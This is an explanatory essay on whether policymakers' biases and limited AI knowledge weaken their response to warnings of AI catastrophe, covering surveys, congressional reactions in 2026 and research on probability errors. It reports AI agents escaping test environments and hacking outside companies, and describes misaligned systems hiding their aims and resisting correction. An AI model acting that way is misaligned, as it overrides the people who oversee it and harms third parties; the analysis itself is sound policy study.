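# How Policymakers' Biases and Limited Technical Background Affect Their Response to Warnings of AI Catastrophe

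## What is the claim, and what does it assume?

Since 2023, prominent AI researchers and company heads have warned governments that advanced AI poses a catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of an event that kills millions of people or does comparable damage. The most serious kind is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Some writers think that policymakers (elected politicians, their staff, and the officials who shape government decisions) give these warnings too little weight because of how policymakers think and the setting they work in.

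The explanation has three parts, each of which could be true without the others. On this account, policymakers have no training in reasoning under uncertainty, so they handle small or unfamiliar probabilities badly. They also know little about how AI works, so they cannot follow or check the argument for danger. And they work amid political conflict, where people judge a claim partly by whose side it helps. A software engineer who wins a seat in parliament brings technical knowledge, but she may still misjudge odds or distrust a warning that suits her opponents.

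### What the warnings say

The best-known warning is a one-sentence statement published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Its signatories called "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, though Meta's leaders did not sign.

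The sentence gives no probability or date and doesn't explain how extinction would happen. The organisers kept it short on purpose, explaining in a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) that people find it difficult to voice the most severe risks and that a short statement might open up discussion. A politician who reads it learns that eminent people are worried but has to look elsewhere for their reasons.

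Those reasons start from how developers make AI. Engineers write ordinary software line by line. To make a modern AI system, they feed large amounts of data to a neural network, a program loosely inspired by the brain, and a training procedure adjusts the network until it performs well. Nobody can simply read off what the system has learned to pursue. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) cites Amodei's guess that researchers understand perhaps 3% of how their systems work. If a system ends up with aims that its makers did not intend, it has a reason to hide the difference and resist correction, even if it is not conscious or malicious, because correction would keep it from reaching those aims. Developers can notice this problem in a weak system and retrain it. The fear is that a superintelligence, an AI system that far surpasses humans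 at nearly all intellectual tasks, might resist successfully. The result would be loss of control, meaning that people could no longer correct or stop the system.

Many in the industry now think this could happen soon. In September 2026, Shirin Ghaffary's *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* described a broad concern among technology companies that AI is close to being able to improve itself, which would leave people less time to find and fix faults. She quoted Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had just joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit, as warning of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

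Some insiders have estimated the risk. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to The Indian Express article *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn of extinction*. Ghaffary reports that Elon Musk puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at up to 20%, and that Amodei puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. These are personal judgements, and they do not all refer to the same event, since things could go very badly without humanity going extinct.

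### Bias, and the standard it needs

The idea that untrained people misjudge such risks comes from psychology. From the 1970s onwards, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky ran experiments on how people estimate probabilities, and found that they rely on heuristics, which are mental shortcuts that usually give a good enough answer quickly. For example, a traveller might choose the restaurant with the most customers. Heuristics also fail in regular ways. A cognitive bias is a systematic error in judgement, measured against a stated standard. A commuter who allows twenty minutes every morning for a drive that takes thirty shows a bias, measured against the actual driving time. In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* applied this research to dangers that threaten humanity as a whole.

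Three more terms help describe good judgement under uncertainty. Calibration is how closely someone's stated confidence matches how often they are right. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. A base rate is how common something is before one considers the particular evidence. For example, someone judging a cousin's plans for a café might first ask how many new businesses survive four years (44%, in a figure that Yudkowsky cites). Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, so a 5% chance of breaking a £600 phone is an expected loss of £30.

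The last of these explains why people who warn of extinction can make their case without claiming the odds are high. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of eight million lives. Whether a government should act on that figure depends on what action would cost, how far it would lower the chance, and whether one in a thousand was a sensible estimate.

Anyone who accuses another person of bias has to supply a standard of correct judgement. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, as Yudkowsky recounts, 88 undergraduates read a description of Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared about discrimination as a student. They then ranked eight statements about her by probability, and 89% placed "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so this ranking breaks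 the rule that P(A and B) can never exceed P(A). Because that rule was the standard, the experimenters could identify the error without knowing anything more about Linda. Weather forecasters can be judged against the record of the actual weather.

Neither kind of standard settles how likely an AI catastrophe is. There is no record of past civilisations that built a superintelligence, and the rules of probability only require a person's estimates to be consistent with one another. Those rules show that an official is wrong to think "AI kills everyone by means of a cyberattack" is more likely than "AI kills everyone". An official who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1%, far below Hubinger's figure, may also be wrong, but nobody can yet show it in the same way. Calling that official biased assumes that the warnings are roughly right.

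The claim also assumes that a lack of training sets policymakers apart from other people. That assumption fails if politicians make the same mistakes as dentists and the undergraduates who ranked the statements about Linda.

The claim that policymakers have limited technical knowledge rests mainly on accounts from people who brief lawmakers. García Martínez, who briefs British parliamentarians for the campaign group ControlAI, found most of those she met only somewhat familiar with AI. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an advocate who declares an interest in the matter complains that policymakers "are still worried about the wrong risks". Such accounts come from people who want legislation and see politicians only in meetings. García Martínez cautions that parliamentarians are usually too polite to tell a visitor they think an argument is stupid.

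### From warning to action

A warning has an effect only if it reaches the policymaker's office and the policymaker understands it, judges the danger likely enough to matter, trusts the people who raise it, and acts. A warning given to the US Senate in 2023 shows where each part of the claim would apply.

On 16 May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement, Altman testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out Altman's remark that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing. So the warning had reached him, but many warnings never reach a policymaker. García Martínez reports that British MPs typically have three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituency business. *Speaking to Congressional staffers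 about AI risk* gives a rough estimate of a hundred items on a congressional staffer's priority list. When a warning goes unread, the cause is a shortage of time, so none of the three parts of the claim is needed to explain it.

Blumenthal then suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on" jobs, which Blumenthal called his own biggest long-term nightmare. A lack of technical knowledge would stop a warning at this point, because someone with no idea how people could lose control of a machine will think of a harm he already knows. Blumenthal can be read more kindly, since he said only "may" and was leading up to a question. Altman also did little to correct him. He answered about jobs and described GPT-4, then his company's newest model, as "a tool, not a creature". Another witness, the scientist Gary Marcus, had to tell the senators that Altman's worst fear was not employment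 and that Altman had never told them what it was. Altman then spoke of "significant harm to the world" but still did not mention extinction. He was therefore responsible for a good part of a failure that the claim attributes to the listener.

Blumenthal's language changed within months. At a later hearing in 2023, according to the *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI*, he spoke of an "existential threat" and of "out-of-control scenarios". One of his examples was a device "in effect programmed to resist any turning off", which was slightly wrong because researchers worry that such resistance could arise without anyone programming it. But a politician can evidently misunderstand the mechanism and still take the danger seriously. Blumenthal already wanted a new regulatory agency, and his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial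 Intelligence* records him asking for licences for AI developers and for outside testing.

Poor reasoning under uncertainty would distort a policymaker's judgment of how likely the danger is. A person may treat a 2% chance as zero, or dismiss an event because nothing like it has happened before. Such errors are hard for outsiders to observe because politicians seldom give probabilities, and Blumenthal gave none at either hearing.

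Political conflict would matter most through its effect on trust. Trust is also hard to separate from the judgement of likelihood, because a policymaker who cannot check an argument has to rely on who is making it. Ghaffary notes that critics have often dismissed technology executives' dire predictions as marketing or as a bid for regulation that would favour the market leaders. Even García Martínez calls the suspicion of hype a fair concern. It is sensible to discount a warning from someone with money at stake, but a politician who discounts it because the other party has taken it up is letting partisanship distort the judgement. Not all politicians split along party lines in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and announced that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Indian Express found both Democrats and Republicans alarmed,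 among them Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Anna Paulina Luna.

The last step is action, and a convinced legislator may lack the power to do much alone. Three years after Blumenthal's hearings, the Senate majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were still writing a bill to regulate AI products. García Martínez recounts in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that one British parliamentarian stopped a briefing halfway through to ask "what can I do about it?" The claim also explains little about this step, because its three parts concern understanding, likelihood and trust. They leave out the beginning and end of the process, where time and power matter more.

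Some campaigners would narrow the claim further. *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, a 2026 essay by the originator of ControlAI's lobbying plan, argues that persuasion is the easiest step. It says that lawmakers care about extinction once they hear of it, and that the real obstacles are getting their attention, informing them and finding something for them to do. If that is right, poor reasoning about probability is not what holds most of them back. The essay's evidence is that 112 British lawmakers have backed ControlAI's campaign. One reader replied that signing a vague statement takes little persuasion, whereas a law that stops companies from making a lot of money would take a great deal. The objection is fair, because signing is easy and reveals little about how likely the signatory thinks the danger is.

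### Two rival explanations

One alternative is that politicians understand the warnings well enough and respond sensibly to their incentives. Preventing a disaster costs money now, and few voters reward a politician for an event that did not happen. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people in and around government whose work touched on AI or biotechnology governance. The interviewees described short-term pressures, competition between states and between agencies, and overstretched attention. One compared lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs". In their summary of obstacles, Nathan and Hyams recorded nothing new at the level of the individual policymaker. This favours the incentives account only mildly, because the sample was small and people describing their own profession notice its pressures more readily than its errors of reasoning.

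Competition with China creates the same kind of incentive. When asked about extinction in September 2026, President Trump told reporters that he was not concerned about it and that he worried about what would happen "if we don't win AI".

The other alternative is that doubt about AI catastrophe is reasonable. A Washington Post editorial, quoted in The Week's *Will AI end humanity?*, argued that the people who build AI have no "special knowledge" of what machines that do not yet exist will become, or of how society will adapt to them. The Post's owner, Jeff Bezos, has co-founded an AI company, so the newspaper has an interest too, but that does not make its argument wrong. Politicians who consult experts will also find them divided. *Difficulties of eschatological policy making*, a summary of a post by Anthropic's Jack Clark, describes camps of experts who each consider the other wildly incorrect,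 and a field where policymakers get little feedback on anything they do.

A single remark can fit all of these accounts. One parliamentarian told García Martínez that if a company's AI posed unacceptable risks, its board would stop it. The parliamentarian may not have known how little a board can see of what goes on inside an AI system, may have wanted a reason to avoid a difficult subject, or may have been making a defensible guess that companies avoid ruining themselves. Other evidence could distinguish the accounts. If ignorance or poor reasoning is the obstacle, briefing and training should change what policymakers believe. If incentives are the obstacle, policymakers could come to believe the warnings and still vote as before. If the doubt is reasonable, it should also turn up among well-informed people who don't hold elected office.

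## Do policymakers dismiss the risk of AI catastrophe?

Policymakers who respond weakly to warnings of AI catastrophe have not necessarily dismissed them. A county commissioner may never have heard that AI researchers fear for human survival. One senator may have heard the warning and think it false, while another believes it and does nothing. Officials who do act do not always believe the worst. Poor reasoning about probability is mainly relevant to the senator who thinks the warning is false.

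### What members of Congress had said

Some months before the alarm of September 2026, an analyst spent a few hundred dollars on a review of what every member of Congress had said publicly about AI. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's statements, and another model, GPT-4o, scored the members on how seriously they took artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks), how much they worried about existential risk, and how much they saw AI as a contest with China. The analyst compared the scores with a measure of each member's ideology.

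The search found no substantial statement from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. The analyst judged that only about 20 members, from both parties, had talked about AGI as if they took it seriously. Worry about existential risk did not follow party lines either, except that most of the most worried members were Democrats. Members of both parties brought up China constantly, and the most conservative were the most likely to talk about little else.

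This evidence covers only what members say in public. A member of the agriculture committee may have heard the warning and taken it seriously but had no occasion to mention it. The scores are also rough. The analyst checked only some of them by hand, found at least one small mistake in the material the model had gathered, and cautioned that politicians often change their positions. Some members also received the label on generous terms. Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, made the list for saying that AI would probably be among the century's most consequential technologies, which he could believe without expecting it ever to match a human being.

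The quotations are more useful than the scores. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat then studying for a master's degree in machine learning, said that Congress could not ignore the danger even at odds of one in a thousand, because "one in a 1000 happens". This is the expected-loss argument. Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican, said that "maybe humankind would've been better off" without AI, but that it was already out and the race was on. He took the danger seriously enough to regret the technology, but didn't think anyone could stop it.

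By the spring of 2026, members of Congress were also raising the subject unprompted. At a House roundtable in April, which the Associated Press covered, the Arizona Republican Eli Crane asked a panel of experts whether people might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, replied that he did not think AI was going to kill us, though he wanted the government to pay for serious safety research. A member who left unworried about extinction would therefore have been agreeing with an expert Congress had invited. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith in Congress to set sensible limits. Neither Crane nor Frost was on the analyst's list, which either missed them or was compiled too early to include them.

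### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Local US politicians had grown uneasy about AI years earlier. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected officials of American counties, towns and townships in 2022 and collected another 504 responses in 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT. The share who wanted government to regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. Among Republicans it rose from 43% to 68%, and among Democrats from 75% to 84%. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

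These officials may not have been thinking of catastrophe. The harms most of them expected were more surveillance (83%) and more misinformation (69%). Just over half (52%) felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, while 30% felt adequately informed. Democrats and Republicans agreed more about what AI would do than about how the government should respond, which suggests that party influenced their policy preferences more than their expectations of AI. The surveys are out of date because they were done before AI systems could work for hours on their own. They still show that politicians' opinions about AI can shift by almost 20 percentage points in a year, though Hatz and colleagues could not rule out causes other than ChatGPT.

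### What security practitioners believe

For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked 111 American national security practitioners, including former under secretaries and retired generals, to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. They ran the survey for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, between 30 April and 15 July 2026.

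Four in ten respondents gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million people or more by 2050, according to *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's press release for the survey. 26% put the chance at 10% or higher. A 5% chance of 10 million deaths is an expected loss of 500,000 lives, so these respondents are not dismissing the risk. But a majority put the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next 50 years below 1%, while Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts it above 10% within a decade.

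Respondents were much more pessimistic about control than about extinction. The median respondent put the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years at 33%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. Someone can consistently give high odds to a loss of control and low odds to extinction if they expect an uncontrolled system to do limited damage. These practitioners seem to disagree with the researchers who warn of extinction more about what would happen after a loss of control than about whether one will occur. Some may also have had a milder failure in mind, such as a single program escaping its operators' control.

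The think tank gave the most publicity to another figure, that 61% put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would accept for the sake of leading the world in AI. That is 61% of the 56 people who gave concrete answers to both underlying questions, or about 34 people. Of these, 25 put the risk above their limit and 9 put it in the same range. Respondents could be counted in the 61% without expecting a catastrophe, because the most common limit was below 1%. For example, the figure would include someone who put the risk at 2% but would accept only 0.5%. Of those asked for a limit, 24% said they were too uncertain to name one.

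The sample probably overrepresents people who see AI as an important policy issue, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge. The think tank invited 350 people through its professional networks and respondents' suggestions, and offered $150 to everyone who finished. The funding came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit behind a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. While 87% of respondents had worked for the US government, only 17% of those (about 16 people, including staff) had worked in or for Congress. The survey therefore provides evidence about security officials but almost none about elected politicians.

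Respondents criticized their colleagues' knowledge of AI, citing a "lack of technical expertise among senior officials" and policymakers "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality". "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. These remarks support the idea that officials know too little about AI, but they do not show that ignorance makes officials complacent. Some respondents thought that leaders overestimated what AI could do in the near term, and one objected that leadership had "focused too much on the risk".

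Many also said the government would not know what to do with a warning it believed, because it had no agreed threshold or procedure for deciding whether to act on a sign of danger. In their foreword, the retired general Jack Shanahan and the think tank's head, Philip Reiner, wrote that the security community had largely judged AI correctly, but that this had not been enough to make its institutions act. If they are right, better reasoning about the odds would not have helped much.

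The timing matters too. Tkeshelashvili pointed out at the launch event that the survey closed just before news broke of an AI system hacking an outside company (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*).

### The alarm of September 2026

That company was Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code. An OpenAI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, had escaped from a test environment and broken into its systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July, and Anthropic admitted on 30 July that its own models had hacked three companies during tests (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In the week of OpenAI's admission, members of Congress introduced bills to test advanced models before release and to make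 sure developers could shut them down. Some lawmakers were therefore acting on AI risk well before the warning that made headlines in the autumn.

That warning came on 8 September from Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He resigned and wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he argued their safety work was too weak for the competitive pressure on it, though he did not call it a sham. He also argued that researchers carried on because they expected a rival to go faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not be making such a decision alone. The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* adds that he hoped American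 companies would agree to slow down together and thought preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable.

His colleagues' comments made the story bigger. Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making an AI system's aims match what people intend), wrote the next day that "Jacob is correct here" and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction could come within the next few years. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views and compared the effect to hearing Boeing's head of safety give one-in-ten odds of catastrophe for the next generation of aircraft.

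Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats but also a handful of Republicans, called for urgent action within days, Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Representative Ro Khanna proposed a federal agency like those for nuclear energy and aviation. Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session of Congress, Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted talks with China on safety, and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Senator Josh Hawley told OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, that his subcommittee was investigating the Hugging Face break-in.

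Sam Silverman, a policy adviser quoted in Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, thought this was the first time most politicians had "actually heard from a researcher". He may well be right about many members of Congress. Researchers signed the 2023 extinction statement, and the scientist Gary Marcus testified before a Senate committee the same month. But most of the 535 members do not sit on that committee, and a search found no substantial statement about AI from 151 of them.

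Other policymakers had heard the warning and were unmoved. The senior Democrat on one congressional committee told Solender, on condition of anonymity, that Coxon was wrong, and that people who made "extreme predictions like that" usually undermined their own credibility. This lawmaker still accepted that Congress needed to understand AI better, but wanted a special committee to do that work because it would be a waste for their own staff to spend time learning the subject.

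Senator Ted Cruz seems to have accepted part of Coxon's warning while being suspicious of Coxon himself. On 9 September he said on television that "this is scary stuff", and he backed a bill that the Democrat Amy Klobuchar was writing about AI-enabled nuclear and biological threats. But he and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, also shared posts questioning whether Coxon had coordinated his warning with non-profits that give to liberal causes. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own.

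The heads of the companies then joined in. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging developers to slow the growth of their models' abilities. Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) also names Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

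Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, answered on 13 September that Congress should not panic, and that rushing into an emergency session to regulate AI would lose the race with China. He was arguing against haste, which does not imply that he thinks the danger is imaginary. President Trump went further the next day. He called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant this as grounds for suspicion, but leaders' requests for regulation that would hurt their own businesses could equally be a reason to believe them.

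The House had little time to pass an AI law, with four working days left before it broke up for the midterm elections. Several bills from a bipartisan AI package had cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the floor, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Jay Obernolte, a Republican who helped write the package, called it "a frustratingly slow process". He hoped that the FRONTIER Act, the bill on the most advanced models, would get a hearing in November. Ignorance of the danger or indifference to it on his part cannot explain the delay.

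### The accord and the bills

The White House moved faster than Congress. On 29 September Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord is voluntary and mainly calls for internal and external auditors to assess the companies' safety, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Officials have since given developers until 31 December to hire the external auditors.

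The president agreed to outside safety checks on AI two weeks after calling its most serious danger a hoax. In June he had already ordered agencies to review advanced models before release if developers volunteered them, and his administration had briefly used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market (Lau, Frame and Lennett 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change of attitude to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an exceptional ability to hack computer systems. He writes that officials had spent the preceding months dismissing concerns about AI and national security. A government can act on a danger it has seen demonstrated while still rejecting the idea that AI might kill everyone. Whether policymakers act is therefore weak evidence of whether they have accepted the warning.

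The elections on 3 November gave Democrats control of both chambers from January. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The question combined the two subjects, so the result doesn't distinguish voters angry about electricity bills from those afraid of superintelligence. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Meanwhile, some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against a select committee on AI because it would take over some of their jurisdiction.

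By early December there were three main bills, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws.

| Bill | Sponsors | Who would test models | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats) and Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Could limit how fast capabilities grow; developers liable for unintended harm to outsiders |
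| MONITOR Act | Sen. Schiff (Democrat) | Independent organisations | A developer would need approval before releasing a model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Trahan (Democrat) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Coxon asked for. The draft would let officials forbid companies from handing AI research over entirely to AI. Its sponsors had published an outline on 19 November in a press release from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The bill is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, since Obernolte, who co-wrote the original FRONTIER Act, has not signed on to the new version. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18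 months.

None of these bills is law. On 4 December the Associated Press found no clear consensus in Congress about which ideas could make it into final legislation, and members had not settled whether federal rules should replace state rules. Sponsoring a bill takes more commitment than posting on X, but far less than passing one. Trump could veto any bill that passes. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House, where Democrats will hold at least 259 seats, and 67 in the Senate, where they will hold at least 56.

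## Which reasoning errors could distort a warning about something that has never happened?

Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so a policymaker who hears a warning about one has to imagine it and guess how likely and how harmful it would be. Psychologists have found that people make systematic mistakes in each of these tasks. Some would lead her to take the warning too lightly, and others would frighten her more than the evidence justifies.

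Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter is the founding text on the subject. It drew on general psychology because, as he noted, nobody had yet run experiments on how people think about existential risk. Psychology then went through a replication crisis, in which researchers repeated many well-known experiments and got different results. In 2018 an AI safety researcher drew up a shorter list of biases that had replicated and seemed likely to distort judgements of AI risk. It included scope neglect, optimism bias, the illusion of control, and sticking with a failing plan because of the effort already put into it. He had AI developers in mind rather than politicians. He dropped the list from his paper because a prospective co-author worried that AI researchers would not know the field.

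*Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Davies and Roy-Stang, 2025) reviews about twenty biases and suggests how each might affect opinions about AI, often in both directions. These suggestions are mostly predictions, and the paper proposes experiments to test them. Most past experiments on these biases used students or members of the public. These experiments show which mistakes policymakers might make, but not whether policymakers make them more often than other people. Testing that requires experiments on politicians.

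### What comes easily to mind

The availability heuristic means judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Yudkowsky's example is flood insurance, which people refuse to buy even when subsidies push the price far below what the risk justifies. A researcher who studied flood plains in 1962 described the people there as "very much prisoners of their experience", because they seemed to prepare for nothing worse than the worst flood they remembered. Dams can increase the average yearly damage, because they stop the small floods, so people take fewer precautions and a large flood does far more harm.

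An official who has seen chatbots invent legal cases could treat that as the worst AI can do. But the flood evidence is observational, and householders may have had other reasons not to buy insurance, such as expecting government aid.

Nobody remembers a human extinction, yet people do not put the chance of one near zero, so availability does not always make people complacent. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 185 Americans for the chance of extinction from any cause within 100 years, and the median answer was 5%. The median among 143 Chinese participants was 15%. A separate survey of 80 specialists in extinction risk, cited in the paper, had a median of 6%. However, answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. When an earlier study asked people to name a time frame for extinction, only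 3.1% chose 100 years or less. A legislator's off-the-cuff figure may therefore reveal little about how she would answer a differently worded question.

Availability can also inflate a fear. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked people how often various things kill. Participants overestimated the rare causes of death and underestimated the common ones, and they did no better after the experimenters told them what to avoid. According to Yudkowsky, participants thought accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about sixteen times as many. A follow-up study found that such errors closely matched how much space newspapers gave each cause.

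AI catastrophe is a common subject in newspapers and even more common in films. Yudkowsky complained that journalists cite the *Terminator* films almost as if they were a historical case. Such films teach viewers nothing about real AI systems, but they may change how likely a disaster seems. A viewer may think it more likely because she can easily picture it, or less likely because the warning sounds like science fiction.

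People's general feelings about a technology also affect their estimates of its risk, which psychologists call the affect heuristic. In one experiment that Yudkowsky describes, people who read about the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power then judged it less risky, although the text had not mentioned risk. The effect was stronger when they had to hurry. A minister who has just heard that AI may cure cancer could think it safer as a result, and one angry about job losses could think it more dangerous. Financial analysts made the same mistake with unfamiliar shares but not with familiar ones, which suggests that knowing a subject well offers some protection.

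### Long stories and many routes

Psychologists call the undergraduates' mistake about Linda, the supposed feminist bank teller, the conjunction fallacy, and professionals make it too. Yudkowsky describes a forecasting congress where one group of analysts estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations in 1983. Another group gave a higher chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would break off relations. In another experiment, business students due to travel to Bangkok would pay an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, but only $7.44 for terrorism insurance on the whole trip, including that flight.

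This result has replicated, but in a weaker form. Davies and Roy-Stang cite a repeat of the Linda experiment in which 58% of people made the error, compared with 89% in the version Yudkowsky describes. Small rewards for a right answer reduced the error rate to 33%, and letting people talk to two others reduced it to 17%. Policymakers seldom make important judgements alone, so they may do better than the students did.

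Suppose an AI catastrophe requires six things to happen, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened. Each step sounds likely, and so does the story as a whole. But the chance that all six happen is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.26

or about one in four. A speaker who adds convincing detail to a story about an AI takeover makes it less probable while making it easier to believe, so the conjunction fallacy tends to inflate fear of any particular scenario.

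People make the opposite error, underestimating the risk, when a disaster could happen in any of several ways. Suppose there are five independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 5% chance. The chance of avoiding all five is 0.95^5, or about 77%, which leaves a 23% chance of catastrophe. A listener who dismisses each route as unlikely will dismiss a total risk almost as large as that of the gripping six-step story.

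Davies and Roy-Stang describe an experiment in which people could bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, or on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red. They consistently chose the first bet, which wins 48% of the time, over the second, which wins 52% of the time. The difference is small, but the choice suggests that people tend to overrate the chance that several likely events all happen, relative to the chance that at least one of several unlikely events does. Yudkowsky argues that extinction resembles the second bet because it could come from any of many causes, including some that nobody has thought of.

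These sums also depend on how someone divides up the problem. If all five routes depend on the same underlying fault, the total could be as low as 5%. A sceptic can make almost any argument look weak by splitting it into more steps, since twelve steps at 80% come to only 7%. That figure is too low if some of the steps aren't necessary. Reassurance can also depend on several things all happening, as when an official feels safe because companies will test their models, the tests will find the faults, and a regulator will then step in.

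People tend to be too sure of their views, whichever way they lean. Yudkowsky describes a study that asked people to answer general knowledge questions with ranges they were 98% confident contained the right answer. Of 1,000 such ranges, 426 missed it, when about 20 should have. Another group received training, which helped, but their ranges still missed 19% of the time. This is a reason to distrust a politician who puts the risk at one in a million without a calculation, and also a researcher who is certain that everyone will die.

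### Growth that starts slowly

Something that doubles at regular intervals looks unimpressive at first. The table compares a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every six months with the forecast of someone who sees the first increase and assumes every later one will be the same size.

| Months | Doubling | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 4 | 3 |
| 18 | 8 | 4 |
| 24 | 16 | 5 |
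| 30 | 32 | 6 |
| 36 | 64 | 7 |

Suppose a quantity doubles every six months, and a forecaster extends the first six months of growth in a straight line. After a year, the forecaster expects threefold growth and the quantity has grown fourfold. After three years, the forecaster expects sevenfold growth and the quantity has grown 64-fold. If some measure of AI ability grew like this, a legislator who tried a chatbot once and extended a straight line would think she had decades to prepare.

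Psychologists have been finding since the 1970s that people underestimate exponential growth. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, summarise the earlier results in a formula. When a series grew by a factor of e^b at each step, people continued it as if the factor were αe^(βb), with α at or slightly above 1 and β typically below 0.2. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, a person shown a series that doubles at each step would continue it with growth of about 15% a step.

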